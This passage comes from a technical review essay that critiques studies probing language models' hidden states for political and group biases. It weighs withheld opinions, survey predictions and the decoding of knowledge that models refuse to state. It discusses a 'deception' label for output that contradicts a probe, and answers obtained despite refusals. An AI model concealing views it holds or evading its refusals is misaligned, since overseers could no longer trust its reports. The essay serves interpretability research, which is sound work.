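Tang and colleagues then applied the probes to pairs of countries, political ideologies, religious branches and gendered careers, such as "male CEO" and "female CEO". A group's win rate is the percentage of pairs in which its member gets the higher score, averaged over the three probes trained on actions, emotions and numbers. A win rate of 50% means no preference. The table shows some results.

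| Model | West over East | Europe over Africa | Left over right | Libertarian over authoritarian | "Female" over "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 65.6 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 61.1 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 75.1 | 55.0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 56.4 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 60.6 | 57.4 |
| CodeLLaMA 13B | 51.7 | 40.1 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
| GPT-J | 48.0 | 51.6 | 71.3 | 63.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-J-4chan | 62.4 | 67.3 | 44.7 | 68.1 | 46.0 |

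In Mistral, Europe won 65.6% of its comparisons with Africa, and left-wing ideologies won 59.6% of theirs with right-wing ones. (One sentence in the discussion states that nearly all the models prefer Africa to Europe. This must be a slip, since the results table has Europe ahead in ten of the thirteen models and the abstract agrees with the table.) The rankings of the three religions were less consistent across models. Christianity ranked first in Mistral, with a win rate of 58.1%, and last in LLaMA 2 7B, with 37.1%.

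The win rate is a crude measure because it ignores the size of a preference and cannot record a tie. If the probe gives Italy a 51% chance of being preferred to Ethiopia, Italy gets a full win, just as it would at 99%. A third of each win rate also comes from the probe trained on numbers, where "more positive" means "greater". It is unclear what it would mean for Europe to be greater than Africa in this sense, and Tang and colleagues do not report the three probes separately.

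The groups are also loosely defined. The Eastern group has 57 countries and the Western group has 138, which together is about as many as there are in the world, so "Western" must include Latin America and much of Africa.

Individual comparisons can also be unstable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released code with sample output for Mistral in which "democrat" beats "libertarian" in one comparison and "libertarian" beats "democrat" in another. This can happen because the hidden state for the second word depends on the first. According to the code's page, the manuscript is unpublished and later versions will probably use different datasets.

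### Pairs that share the same words

Many of the win rates are only a few points from 50%, so it matters how much they could vary by chance. The East-West comparison has 57 × 138 = 7,866 possible pairs. If these were independent, like coin tosses, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be 0.5/√7,866, or about 0.6 percentage points. CodeLLaMA 7B and LLaMA 2 13B both had a win rate of 53.1% for the West, which on this calculation is more than five standard errors above 50% and almost certainly not due to chance.

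But the pairs are not independent. If "Japan" happens to get a high score, it will beat most of the 138 Western countries, so one chance score can affect 138 results. If we treat the 195 country names as the units, the standard error is roughly 0.5/√195, or 3.6 points. At 53.1%, the result is less than one standard error above 50% and could easily be chance.

This is a rough calculation. A better one would ask how much the win rate would vary if we dealt the 195 names at random into groups of 57 and 138. Assuming that each country has a single fixed score, the standard deviation is

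√[(57 + 138 + 1) / (12 × 57 × 138)]

which is 4.6 points, so the evidence from 53.1% is weaker still. WEAT already handles this correctly. Caliskan and colleagues calculate its p-values by reshuffling words between groups, and they stress that the "subjects" of their experiments are words.

Tang and colleagues instead used the Clopper-Pearson test, which assumes independent trials, and marked a win rate of 53.1% as significant. They did not mark 52.3%, which would also have been significant in a test on all 7,866 pairs, so they may have tested only a sample of the pairs. The sampled pairs would still not be independent, because they would share the same 195 names.

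The larger leans are better supported. Tang and colleagues marked the East-West lean as significant in nine of the thirteen models. In five of those, including Mistral, the lean is more than two standard errors from 50% under both word-based calculations. Mistral's 65.6% for Europe over Africa is also more than two standard errors from 50%, since the two continents have about a hundred countries in total, which gives a standard error of 5 or 6 points.

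The political results are harder to judge, because there are only 70 left- and right-wing ideologies. If they split evenly between left and right, the standard error is 6 or 7 points. The 73.2% for LLaMA 2 7B is more than three standard errors above 50%, but Mistral's 59.6% is only about one and a half above.

The left-wing ideologies came out ahead in twelve of the thirteen models. GPT-4 supplied the list of ideologies and people checked it. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all saw the same list and anything odd about it would affect all of them. If it included fascism on the right and nothing equally reviled on the left, for example, most models would appear to lean left.

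Tang and colleagues' summary figure for bias has a related problem. It is the average distance from 50% in either direction, which comes to 6.3 points for East and West. Chance alone would produce an average of roughly 3 or 4 points, because distances in opposite directions don't cancel out.

A lean could also be real but have nothing to do with positivity. European and African country names differ in how often they appear in English text and in how the model splits them into tokens, and many directions in the hidden states would separate the two groups to some extent. Tang and colleagues argue that their probe is unlikely to line up with a controversial comparison by chance, because training a linear probe leads to the same solution from any starting point. This rules out luck in training, but the solution could still line up with an irrelevant difference between the groups.

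An experimenter could check this result with control probes by shuffling the labels on the emotion words, training a hundred probes on different shuffles, and counting how often Europe scores higher than Africa by at least as much as it did in Mistral. Tang and colleagues do not report such a test.

### What GPT-J adds

GPT-J is an older model with no assistant training, so nobody taught it to be neutral or to decline political questions. Tang and colleagues used human labels for its probes because it couldn't reliably answer even the harmless questions. Yet left-wing ideologies won 71.3% of comparisons in GPT-J, more than in any other model except LLaMA 2 7B. Tang and colleagues also tested WizardVicuna, where the left won 61.1% of comparisons in the standard version and 65.3% in a version without safety training. Evidently, this kind of lean can appear even in a model that isn't withholding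 opinions.

Tang and colleagues also tested a copy of GPT-J further trained on posts from 4chan's far-right politics board. The win rate for left-wing ideologies fell from 71.3% to 44.7%, and the win rate for "female" careers fell from 57.7% to 46.0%. This is the best evidence that the probe measures something meaningful, because the further training had a known political slant and the scores moved in that direction.

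The 26.6-point fall is large even by the word-based standard, and an odd list of ideologies can't easily explain it, because both versions of GPT-J were tested on the same list. The retrained model's 44.7% is less than one standard error from 50%, so the shift to the right is better established than the claim that the retrained model leans right. The evidence comes from just one pair of models.

The same result counts against calling the lean "withheld". GPT-J learned to continue text by people of every political persuasion, and it has no default persona whose stance it could be hiding. The simplest explanation is that its hidden states reflect which words appear together in its training text. On a far-right forum, the names of left-wing ideologies tend to appear among insults, so training on the forum makes the probe score those names more negatively.

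Still, Mistral may have acquired a real preference for left-wing ideologies from its training text and then learned in assistant training not to state it. But the probe would give much the same result if Mistral had only learned the associations, as GPT-J apparently did.

Tang and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions doesn't remove bias from their hidden states. For models such as Mistral and LLaMA 2, they tested only versions trained this way, so their results show that bias is present after the training but not whether the training reduced it.

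### Association and endorsement

Associating a group with good things is different from judging the group to be good. Most English speakers, including farmers hoping for rain, connect "sunshine" with happiness more easily than they do "rain". The prompts also make it easy to confuse association with preference, because they ask which word is "more positive", not which one the model prefers. On the page for their code, Tang and colleagues describe the result more cautiously than in the paper's title, saying that Mistral associates "democrat" and "libertarian" with more positive emotions than "republican" and "authoritarian".

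Word embeddings contain strong associations but have no opinions to withhold, because they are tables of numbers that cannot answer questions or make choices. Caliskan and colleagues tested GloVe, a set of embeddings computed from 840 billion tokens of web text, and found that women's names were closer to family words and men's names to career words. Some of the associations also reflect facts about the world. For 50 occupations, the association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in the job.

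Caliskan and colleagues suggest a new null hypothesis for research on human prejudice. Before proposing a more complicated explanation for a biased decision, researchers should check whether the person could have absorbed the bias just by learning the language. The same precaution makes sense for language models, which learn almost everything they know from text. Writers state some judgements openly and only imply others, and *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that WEAT measures the joint effect of explicit and implicit bias.

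Psychologists have had a similar dispute over whether a high score on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which inspired WEAT, reveals a person's own attitude. People taking the IAT sort words with two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share one key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairing is reversed. Most people are faster in the first round, and the difference in speed is their score. Researchers have used the same procedure with racial groups.

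Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, argued that IAT scores reflect the associations people have met in their environment, whether or not they agree with them. In one study, students took an IAT about apples and candy bars, then chose one to keep. Their stated preferences predicted their choice, but their IAT scores did not. In another study, participants memorised word pairs that linked old people with good qualities and young people with bad ones. This changed their IAT scores but not their stated attitudes.

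Nosek and Hansen, in *The associations in our heads belong to us*, disagreed. Using 158 samples totaling 107,709 participants, they compared IAT scores with people's own stated attitudes and with their beliefs about what their culture thinks. Scores were related to both, but stated attitudes fully accounted for the link with cultural beliefs. They also argued that an association belongs to a person if it is present in their mind and influences what they think, feel and do, regardless of where it came from.

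Mere exposure doesn't seem to fully explain IAT scores either. Siegel, Sigall and Huber (2011), in *The IAT is sensitive to the perceived accuracy of newly learned associations*, taught students to associate good or bad adjectives with two fictional peoples, the Luupites and the Niffites. Some students first flipped a coin to decide which people would get the good adjectives, so they knew the pairing was arbitrary. They still learned it, but it affected their IAT scores less than it affected the scores of students who believed the adjectives were accurate. In another experiment, putting "not" before each adjective reversed the preference.

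A similar experiment would be informative for language models. The 4chan posts presumably contain both hostile associations and hostile opinions, so either could have caused the change in GPT-J. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on text that insults left-wing ideologies and another on text that quotes the same insults to reject them. If the probe's scores fell equally in both copies, the probe would be measuring association. If they fell only in the first, the probe would at least be sensitive to whether the text endorses the insults, though the endorsement would still be the writers'.

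Nosek and Hansen's criterion doesn't support the claim that Mistral has a withheld preference, because it also requires an effect on the person's behaviour. Tang and colleagues did not measure choices on the subjects the models declined to discuss, and they did not use steering. They could have asked Mistral to rank equally good grant applications from hospitals in Italy, Ethiopia and other countries, and checked whether applications from countries with higher probe scores ranked higher. Later researchers have come closer to such a test by fitting utilities to models' choices and by checking probes pair by pair on judgements that models refuse to give.

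## Probes trained on other people's opinions: lawmakers and survey groups

Researchers who have no labels for a model's opinions can use labels from people instead. Members of Congress vote publicly hundreds of times a year, and pollsters publish how thousands of Americans answer questions about guns, taxes and immigration. Probes trained on these records deal with politics directly, whereas Tang and colleagues had to start from words like "happy" and "sad". The drawback is that none of these labels describe the model's own opinions.

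### Lawmakers' votes as labels

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) takes its labels from DW-NOMINATE, a method political scientists use to assign lawmakers positions based on their voting records. Lawmakers who usually vote together get positions close together. The first coordinate runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

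The experiment covered the president and everyone who served in the 116th Congress (2019–2021), 552 people in total. For each person, Kim and colleagues asked a model to generate a statement by that politician and started the reply with "In 2019, [politician's name] said that". They then recorded the model's activations before it wrote the statement.

Kim and colleagues probed attention heads instead of whole hidden states. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and each head produces its own short vector. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they trained 1,024 ridge probes on it. They did the same with Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They trained each probe on half of the lawmakers, used it to predict the scores of the other half, and then swapped the halves.

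The probes were evaluated with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the distances between positions. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these figures slightly, to between 0.864 and 0.885. Most of the good heads were in the middle layers.

Party membership accounts for a large part of these correlations. Suppose that the two parties are the same size and that every Republican's score is to the right of every Democrat's, which is roughly true of this Congress. If a probe separates the parties perfectly, its rank correlation is

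ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

where *r* is the rank correlation within each party. A probe that ordered the members of each party at random would still score 0.75. At 0.854, *r* is about 0.4, so the best Llama 2 probe has some information about who is a moderate and who is not, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers as a control, the correlation dropped to about 0.15, roughly the highest value expected by chance among a thousand attention heads. Small neural networks predicted the scores about as well as the linear probes did (0.855, 0.838 and 0.872), so a linear probe seems to be enough.

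They also replaced each score *y* with sin(10*y*), which destroys the left-to-right order, and the best heads still reached about 0.5. Party may explain this too, because knowing someone's party still helps to predict the new label. For example, a Democrat at −0.4 gets 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96.

### Spelling politicians' names backwards

Language models are trained on a lot of text about American politicians, probably including their DW-NOMINATE scores. A probe might therefore detect information the model has stored about a politician's name, whether or not the model is preparing to write from that politician's perspective.

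In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) tested this by asking models to reverse the characters in a politician's name and output nothing else, a task with no political content. The table shows the rank correlation for the best head in each condition.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a statement by a member of the 116th Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
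| Reverse the letters of the same politician's name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Write a statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

A probe can predict Ted Cruz's political position even when the model is about to write his name backwards, a task that doesn't require his voting record. The correlations are close to the 0.75 that a probe could get from party alone. Most of what the original probes found may therefore be the politician's reputation, which the model retrieves whenever it processes the name.

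Nourji argues that the political prompt adds something beyond the name, because the correlations are higher and different heads perform well. He ranked all the heads by their performance in each condition. The rankings for Congress and the European Parliament correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.92, but with the name-reversal ranking at 0.48 to 0.62. However, the two political prompts share nearly all their wording and both end with "said that", whereas the name-reversal prompt stops before the reply begins. This difference in format could explain some of the difference in rankings.

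For the European Parliament, Nourji used scores that Hix, Noury and Roland had computed from the votes of 695 members between 1999 and 2004. Probes for the Congresses of those years reached 0.798 to 0.874, so the age of the data doesn't explain the lower correlations for the Parliament. Nourji suggests that European members appear less often in English text, and that the American liberal–conservative axis may fit their politics poorly. The language of the prompt could also matter. Nourji cites studies, including *Multilingual political views of large language models* (2025) by Gurgurov and colleagues, showing that the language of a question can shift the ideology of a model's output.

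### From names to other text

To test whether the probes detect more than the reputations of politicians, Kim and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on lawmakers to 400 news outlets. They prompted each model for a statement from a news source and began its reply with the outlet's name and "reported that". They compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst rate articles. The rank correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.798 in Llama 2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna.

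The probes therefore respond to something that politicians and news outlets have in common. That could still be reputation, because the models' training text discusses the politics of Fox News as well as those of Ted Cruz.

In a more informative test, Kim and colleagues applied the probes token by token to essays that models wrote on policy issues. The scores moved towards the liberal end when a model wrote that "those who support immigration argue that it can bring many benefits", and towards the conservative end when it wrote that "immigration can cause problems". Kim and colleagues present these as examples and leave a systematic evaluation to later work. In the first example, the probe gave a liberal reading even though the model attributed the argument to supporters of immigration and did not endorse it.

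According to Nourji, Zhang (2025) found that the politician-trained probe's direction transferred to detecting bias in text but not to simulating how people vote, and that it matched the conservative end of the spectrum more reliably than the liberal end. Neither task is quite the same as detecting a model's own views, so these results are only indirect evidence about using the probe for that purpose.

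A single axis may also confuse different political concepts with each other, as Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. Someone who wants lower taxes and legal drugs, for instance, is conservative on one issue and liberal on the other, but would look moderate on a single score that averages the two. The paper instead learns directions in a framework with four dimensions. The problem is mild in Congress, where party predicts most votes, but no party discipline makes a language model's answers consistent across issues.

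### A partisan direction from tweets

Voting records show politicians' positions but not how they talk. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) trained probes to predict the party of members of Congress from 190,491 of their tweets. The probes used the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token of each tweet. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first few layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and eventually reached 0.945.

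When Tam asked the model which party the author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. She concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show. But the apparent 30-point gap is misleading because it compares the probe's AUROC with the model's accuracy, which she acknowledges are different measures. At layer 18, the average probe scores for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and the parties were equally common, the best threshold would classify about 83% of tweets correctly.

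That still leaves a gap of almost 20 points. However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on well over a hundred thousand labelled tweets, while the model was given only an instruction.

Tam then used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few "features" in a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing. Hers had 32,768 features, and at most 64 could be active at once.

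One of the most heavily weighted features responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. The thirty tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another feature responded to talk of voting rights and democracy, and its top thirty tweets were all Democratic.

These features look like a topic confound, since Republicans and Democrats tweet about different things. Tam could test this by balancing topics between the parties and keeping all tweets from some politicians out of the training data, so that the probe couldn't rely on individual style either.

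In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) also use sparse autoencoders on political text, but to study a model's "ideological depth", which they define as its ability to follow political instructions combined with the richness of its internal political features. A model could score highly on both by playing socialists and libertarians well, even if it had no preference between them.

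### Steering political text

To test whether their direction influences what a model writes, Kim and colleagues added it to the outputs of between 16 and 96 attention heads at every token. They asked three models for statements on nine issues and began each reply with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". They used seven steering strengths and six choices of how many heads to change, which produced 1,134 statements in total. GPT-4o rated the statements on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Kim and colleagues had first compared its ratings with those of ten people from across the political spectrum and found close agreement.

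Adding the direction made the essays more conservative, and subtracting it made them more liberal. With at least 64 heads changed, the correlation between steering strength and rating was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. It also worked on a car workers' strike that took place after Llama 2's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling what politicians had said about the event. The text became incoherent beyond the strongest settings.

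Kim and colleagues learned the direction from sentences about what other people said, but steering the model along it also changed sentences that begin with "I believe". This is the best evidence that the probe found more than a list of those people's reputations. A model seems to use at least some of the same machinery to represent other people's opinions and to write opinions in the first person.

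Tam steered Llama 3.1 with her tweet direction on 150 prompts and found that stance and style don't always change together. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage, and when steered right, it predicted a nightmare for taxpayers. But both versions opposed repealing Obamacare. The left-steered one invented a quotation from the Democrat Harry Reid, and the right-steered one cited medical associations.

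For the prompt "Packing the Supreme Court would be", the left-steered model generated an attack on the idea and attributed it to Barack Obama. The right-steered model generated text that called it a power grab by Trump and then explained that a larger court would be constitutional. In cases like these, the direction seems to affect the people and phrases in the text more than its conclusion.

Tam also tried removing the direction by subtracting each hidden state's component along the probe's weights. The model then continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning about patient care and doctors' autonomy, while its continuations on Obamacare and the Supreme Court still leaned left in Tam's judgement. The continuations should have been neutral if the direction were the only place where the model kept a partisan lean. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread over several directions or may reappear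 in later layers. Another possibility is that the direction mostly encodes how partisans write.

Tam concludes more broadly that the model infers its user's politics and adjusts its answers to match. The experiments described here don't establish that, because the tweets were texts to classify rather than messages from users asking for advice, and Tam herself moved the hidden states to the left or right.

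### Liberal and conservative personas

The politician probes work when a model is preparing to speak for someone else, but they may not measure the same thing when it speaks as an assistant. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) compared the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B when it was told to respond as a liberal Democrat, a conservative Republican or a helpful AI assistant, and when it was given no such instruction.

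They built a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction in each condition, using differences of means between ten pairs of opposite words, and measured where 9,493 common words fell on both. Words closer to "good" tended to be closer to "liberal" under the liberal persona, with a correlation of 0.75, and closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.02 with no persona and 0.21 with the helpful assistant.

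This readout comes closer to measuring a stance than a politician probe does, because it tests whether the model represents liberal things as good, not just whether it represents them as liberal. The default model shows little preference for either side on this measure.

Kozlowski and colleagues got a different result from the same model using probes for truth and for moral acceptability. They trained the probes on uncontroversial examples, without a persona, and applied them to disputed statements. With no instruction, the probes classified most positions that liberals typically endorse as true or acceptable. For factual claims favoured by liberals, the linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no instruction, 98% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative one. For moral positions favoured by conservatives, the median probability of acceptability was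 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

The lean without a persona also appears in the model's answers, so it is not a withheld opinion. Kozlowski and colleagues report that Llama tends to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones when it has no system prompt. Some of the disputed claims concern matters of fact, such as whether massive voter fraud occurred in 2020, so a one-sided reading may reflect evidence rather than political sympathy.

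The changes were similar in eight models from four families. They also resembled the differences between word embeddings trained on liberal and conservative text, with an average correlation of 0.64. A short instruction can therefore give a model roughly the associations it would have learned from reading only one side's text.

### The survey answers of 22 groups

Polls provide labels for ordinary people's opinions on particular questions, so they avoid placing everyone on a single axis. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with people's answers. Some prompts contained only the question, while others also described a demographic group to test whether the model would answer like its members.

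In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang trained probes on language models' activations to predict how 22 groups answer survey questions. They report that the probes match the human answers 52–66% better than the models' outputs do.

The site Paper Notes gives further details in its summary of *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*. Each prompt names a group, such as people who didn't finish high school, and asks a question with two or three possible answers. If *x* is the hidden state, the probe's predicted share for answer *k* is

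π̂ₖ = exp(θₖ·x) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ·x)

where each answer has its own list of weights θ. This is the logistic probe extended to more than two options. The labels are the shares of the group that chose each answer in surveys from the Pew Research Center, and the test questions are absent from the training set.

The measure of success is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σₖ πₖ log(πₖ / π̂ₖ)

where π is the true set of shares. It is zero for a perfect prediction and grows quickly when the prediction gives a small share to an answer that many people chose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence was 66% lower for the probe than for the output on questions with two options, and 52% lower on questions with three. The reductions were 67% and 50% for Mistral 7B, and 82% and 71% for Vicuna 7B.

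A 66% improvement in KL divergence can come merely from less confident predictions. Suppose that 60% of a group favours rent caps and 40% opposes them. If the model's output gives 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.311. A probe that gives 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.105, which is 66% lower, but it predicts the same majority and still overestimates its size.

### The bottleneck at the output

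Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap to the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every next token. They found knowledge of opinions builds up quickly in the middle layers. According to the Paper Notes summary of *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, it levels off around layer 15 but isn't lost afterwards, so probes on the last layer do as well as probes on the best layer. Retraining only the unembedding reduced Llama's KL divergence by 61.8% on questions with two options and 46.4% on questions with three, most of the reduction the probes achieved.

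Ignoring some rescaling, a model gives token *v* a probability proportional to exp(u_v·x), where x is the last-layer activation and u_v is that token's row of the unembedding. A probe on the same layer gives answer *k* a probability proportional to exp(θₖ·x), where θₖ is the probe's weight vector for that answer. The two differ only in their weights, so retraining the unembedding on survey answers is nearly the same as training a probe on them.

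So the hidden state contains information that supports better predictions, though not necessarily a finished forecast that the model fails to output, as "bottleneck" suggests. The unembedding was trained to predict the next token in all kinds of text, and that training didn't require the probabilities of "A" and "B" to match the percentages in a Pew survey.

Next-token probabilities may understate what a model can report about a group's opinions. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* compares the probe with these probabilities, but *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* finds that models can describe a group's distribution of answers in words better than they can reproduce it by sampling. An experimenter should ask the model directly what percentage of the group would choose each answer before concluding that it encodes more than it can express.

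Jahanparast and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in the attention heads that respond to particular groups. According to the Paper Notes summary, they scored each feature by how well it detects that the prompt mentions a group, and the best features in layers 10 to 16 were almost perfect. Replacing one group's features with another's moved the output an average of 44% of the way towards the model's own answers for the second group, and 94% of the way when the switch was from people without a high-school diploma to college graduates.

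These features show that the model represents whom it is supposed to answer for, and that this affects its answers. They don't contain the opinions themselves. The experiment also left out switches between ideological groups because too few features were specific to those groups.

### Why a probe can beat the output

When a probe is more accurate than a model's output, the usual interpretation is that the model encodes information that its output doesn't reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this interpretation using factual questions and two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared the probability each model gave to the right answer with the output of a logistic probe on the model's last hidden state. The accuracies for GPT-J were as follows.

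| Dataset | Direct answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by confidence. They use "deception" for cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, although they stress that the label implies no intention. They use "confabulation" for cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, and "heterogeneity" for cases where each method does better on different questions.

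Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. CREAK had a significant number, but the probe also made many errors there, and the direct answers were no better than guessing, which suggests that the prompt worked badly. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template per experiment and expect that better ones exist.

Most of the probes' advantage came from calibration. A method is well calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas GPT-J's direct answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Combining the two methods beat the probe alone in four of six cases, as expected if each has information the other lacks. Liu and colleagues also retrained GPT2-XL on the questions, which gave its direct answers training similar to the probe's. The retrained model beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ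 and 4.0 on CREAK but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

Calibration should matter even more for survey answers than for factual ones, because the right answer to a survey question is a set of percentages and KL divergence heavily penalizes overconfidence. On a factual question, which has one right answer, an overconfident model can still get full marks for accuracy. A probe could learn from its training labels alone that large groups are rarely unanimous, or that few people choose the most extreme option. Its predictions would then include knowledge about surveys that the model had never applied to its output.

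"Yes" is the conservative answer to some questions and the liberal answer to others. To predict that Republicans lean towards "yes" on one question and "no" on another, a linear probe needs information about how the group relates to each question. The probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't derive this relationship from separate information about the group and the question. If it predicts such reversals on new questions, the model has probably already computed the relationship.

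An experimenter could separate these explanations by using only the differences between groups as the target. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour a policy, the target would be the 30-point difference, and the answer's general popularity would cancel out. It would also help to compare the probe with the model's output after dividing all the model's scores by a constant, chosen on training questions to correct overconfidence. If this rescaling recovered most of the 66%, most of the improvement would come from calibration.

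### Represented and held opinions

Suppose that calibration explains only a little and that the hidden states contain accurate forecasts for all 22 groups. The model would then represent both the conservative view that the city shouldn't cap rents and the liberal view that it should, but it can't hold both. An experimenter can't tell which one it holds, if either, from the accuracy of the two forecasts, because a good pollster can predict Republicans and Democrats equally well.

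Leaving the group out of the prompt doesn't solve this. The probe would still return percentages, because its formula makes the shares add up to 1 whatever the hidden state contains. But all of its labels were human answers, so it would be predicting how some unspecified people would respond. If its predictions matched the answers of young graduates, that might only mean that young graduates wrote much of the training text.

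A politician probe has the same weakness. Its score for a Republican senator is about the senator, not the model, just as the unsupervised probes' readings were about Alice. The best argument for using it on the model anyway comes from the steering results. A direction learned from other people's statements also changes what the model writes after "I believe", so any stance of the model's own might well lie along the same direction. However, steering would have the same effect if the direction only controlled the slant of what the model writes next, whoever is supposed to be speaking. A novelist also changes the slant of the words to suit a character, such as a bigot, whose views the novelist may not share.

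The probe's readings in the default role would be evidence of a held opinion only if they also predicted behaviour such as the essay marks. We cannot test this with labels from Congress or Pew.

### Reading a neutral answer

If a model explains the arguments for rent caps and housing vouchers without choosing between them, a politician probe's score will probably move left during the tenants' arguments and right during the landlords', judging by the immigration example. This would show that the model distinguishes the two perspectives as it writes, which it must do to describe them.

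Several things besides the model's true position affect the average over the whole answer. The average will lean left if the tenants' arguments take up more space, if the answer uses words that Democrats favour, or if Democrats talk about rents more often.

Even the zero point of the scores is doubtful, because Kim and colleagues trained their probes at the words "said that", and hidden states in the middle of an essay have different averages, which could shift every score in the same direction. Their own results give reason to suspect such a shift. The probe readings for Mistral's essays on a range of policy issues seemed to lean conservative, but GPT-4o rated Mistral's unsteered essays on the nine steering issues as liberal on average.

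Applying a probe at the last token of the question keeps the words of the answer out of its input, but its output can still reflect the topic, the user's apparent politics, an upcoming refusal or the slant of the coming answer.

Some of these explanations are easy to test. The experimenter could paste the model's neutral answer into a new conversation as someone else's writing and ask the model to proofread it. If each token gets the same score as before, the scores depend on the words and not on whose answer it is. The experimenter could also swap the order of the two policies and compare the reading with those for dozens of other neutral answers on the same topic. A lean that remained after these tests would be a reason to check the model's choices about rents. A reading near zero would not show that the model has no preference, because the probe may have learned a direction that doesn't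 capture it.

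## Judgements and political topics that models are trained to refuse

The labels for a politician probe come from people's votes, so the probe can at best predict what those people think. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) took their labels from the models' answers instead. They asked the models for numbers that assistants often decline to give, such as the average IQ of a country's people or the percentage of lawyers who regularly lie at work. Then they tested whether a linear probe could predict these answers from the hidden states the model computed while processing harmless text.

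### Refused estimates in a neutral sentence

The experiment covered 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 fictional people, with about a dozen numerical questions for each group. The models were the 9-billion and 2-billion-parameter assistant versions of Google's Gemma 2, and Yi-6B-Chat from the Chinese company 01.AI. The labels were answers that Shrivastava and Holtzman had obtained despite the models' refusals.

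The hidden states came from a different prompt, "This document describes [entity]", where [entity] was the name of a country, job or person. The experimenters recorded the hidden state at the last token and fitted a separate ridge probe at each layer. They then measured the Pearson correlation between each probe's predictions and the model's answers for entities left out of the probe's training.

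For Gemma 2 9B, the correlations were around 0.7 on most questions, and some exceeded 0.9. The two smaller models had clearly lower correlations, though many were still around 0.6. In all three models, the probe predicted the answers about a country's average IQ with a correlation above 0.8. On average, results were best for countries and much weaker for political leaders and fictional people.

The neutral sentence is the best part of the design. At the end of "This document describes lawyers", the model has no question to refuse, so an upcoming refusal can't explain the probe's success. The wording is also the same for every entity and doesn't mention honesty or IQ, so whatever the probe finds must come from the word "lawyers".

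However, the models refused only some of the questions. The table shows the percentage of entities for which each model refused a direct question.

| Question | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty of an occupation | 100.0 | 98.2 | 31.8 |
| Average IQ of an occupation | 80.2 | 84.1 | 22.4 |
| Percentage of women in an occupation | 10.3 | 100.0 | 6.7 |
| Yearly income of an occupation | 0.0 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
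| Average IQ of a country | 78.8 | 96.4 | 58.1 |
| Infant mortality of a country | 9.5 | 100.0 | 0.5 |

Gemma 2 9B always refused to estimate how dishonest an occupation is but never refused to estimate its income. A probe that predicts Gemma's answers about income therefore recovers information the model already gives when prompted. A fair test of withheld information would count only questions that the tested model nearly always refuses.

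### From base model to assistant

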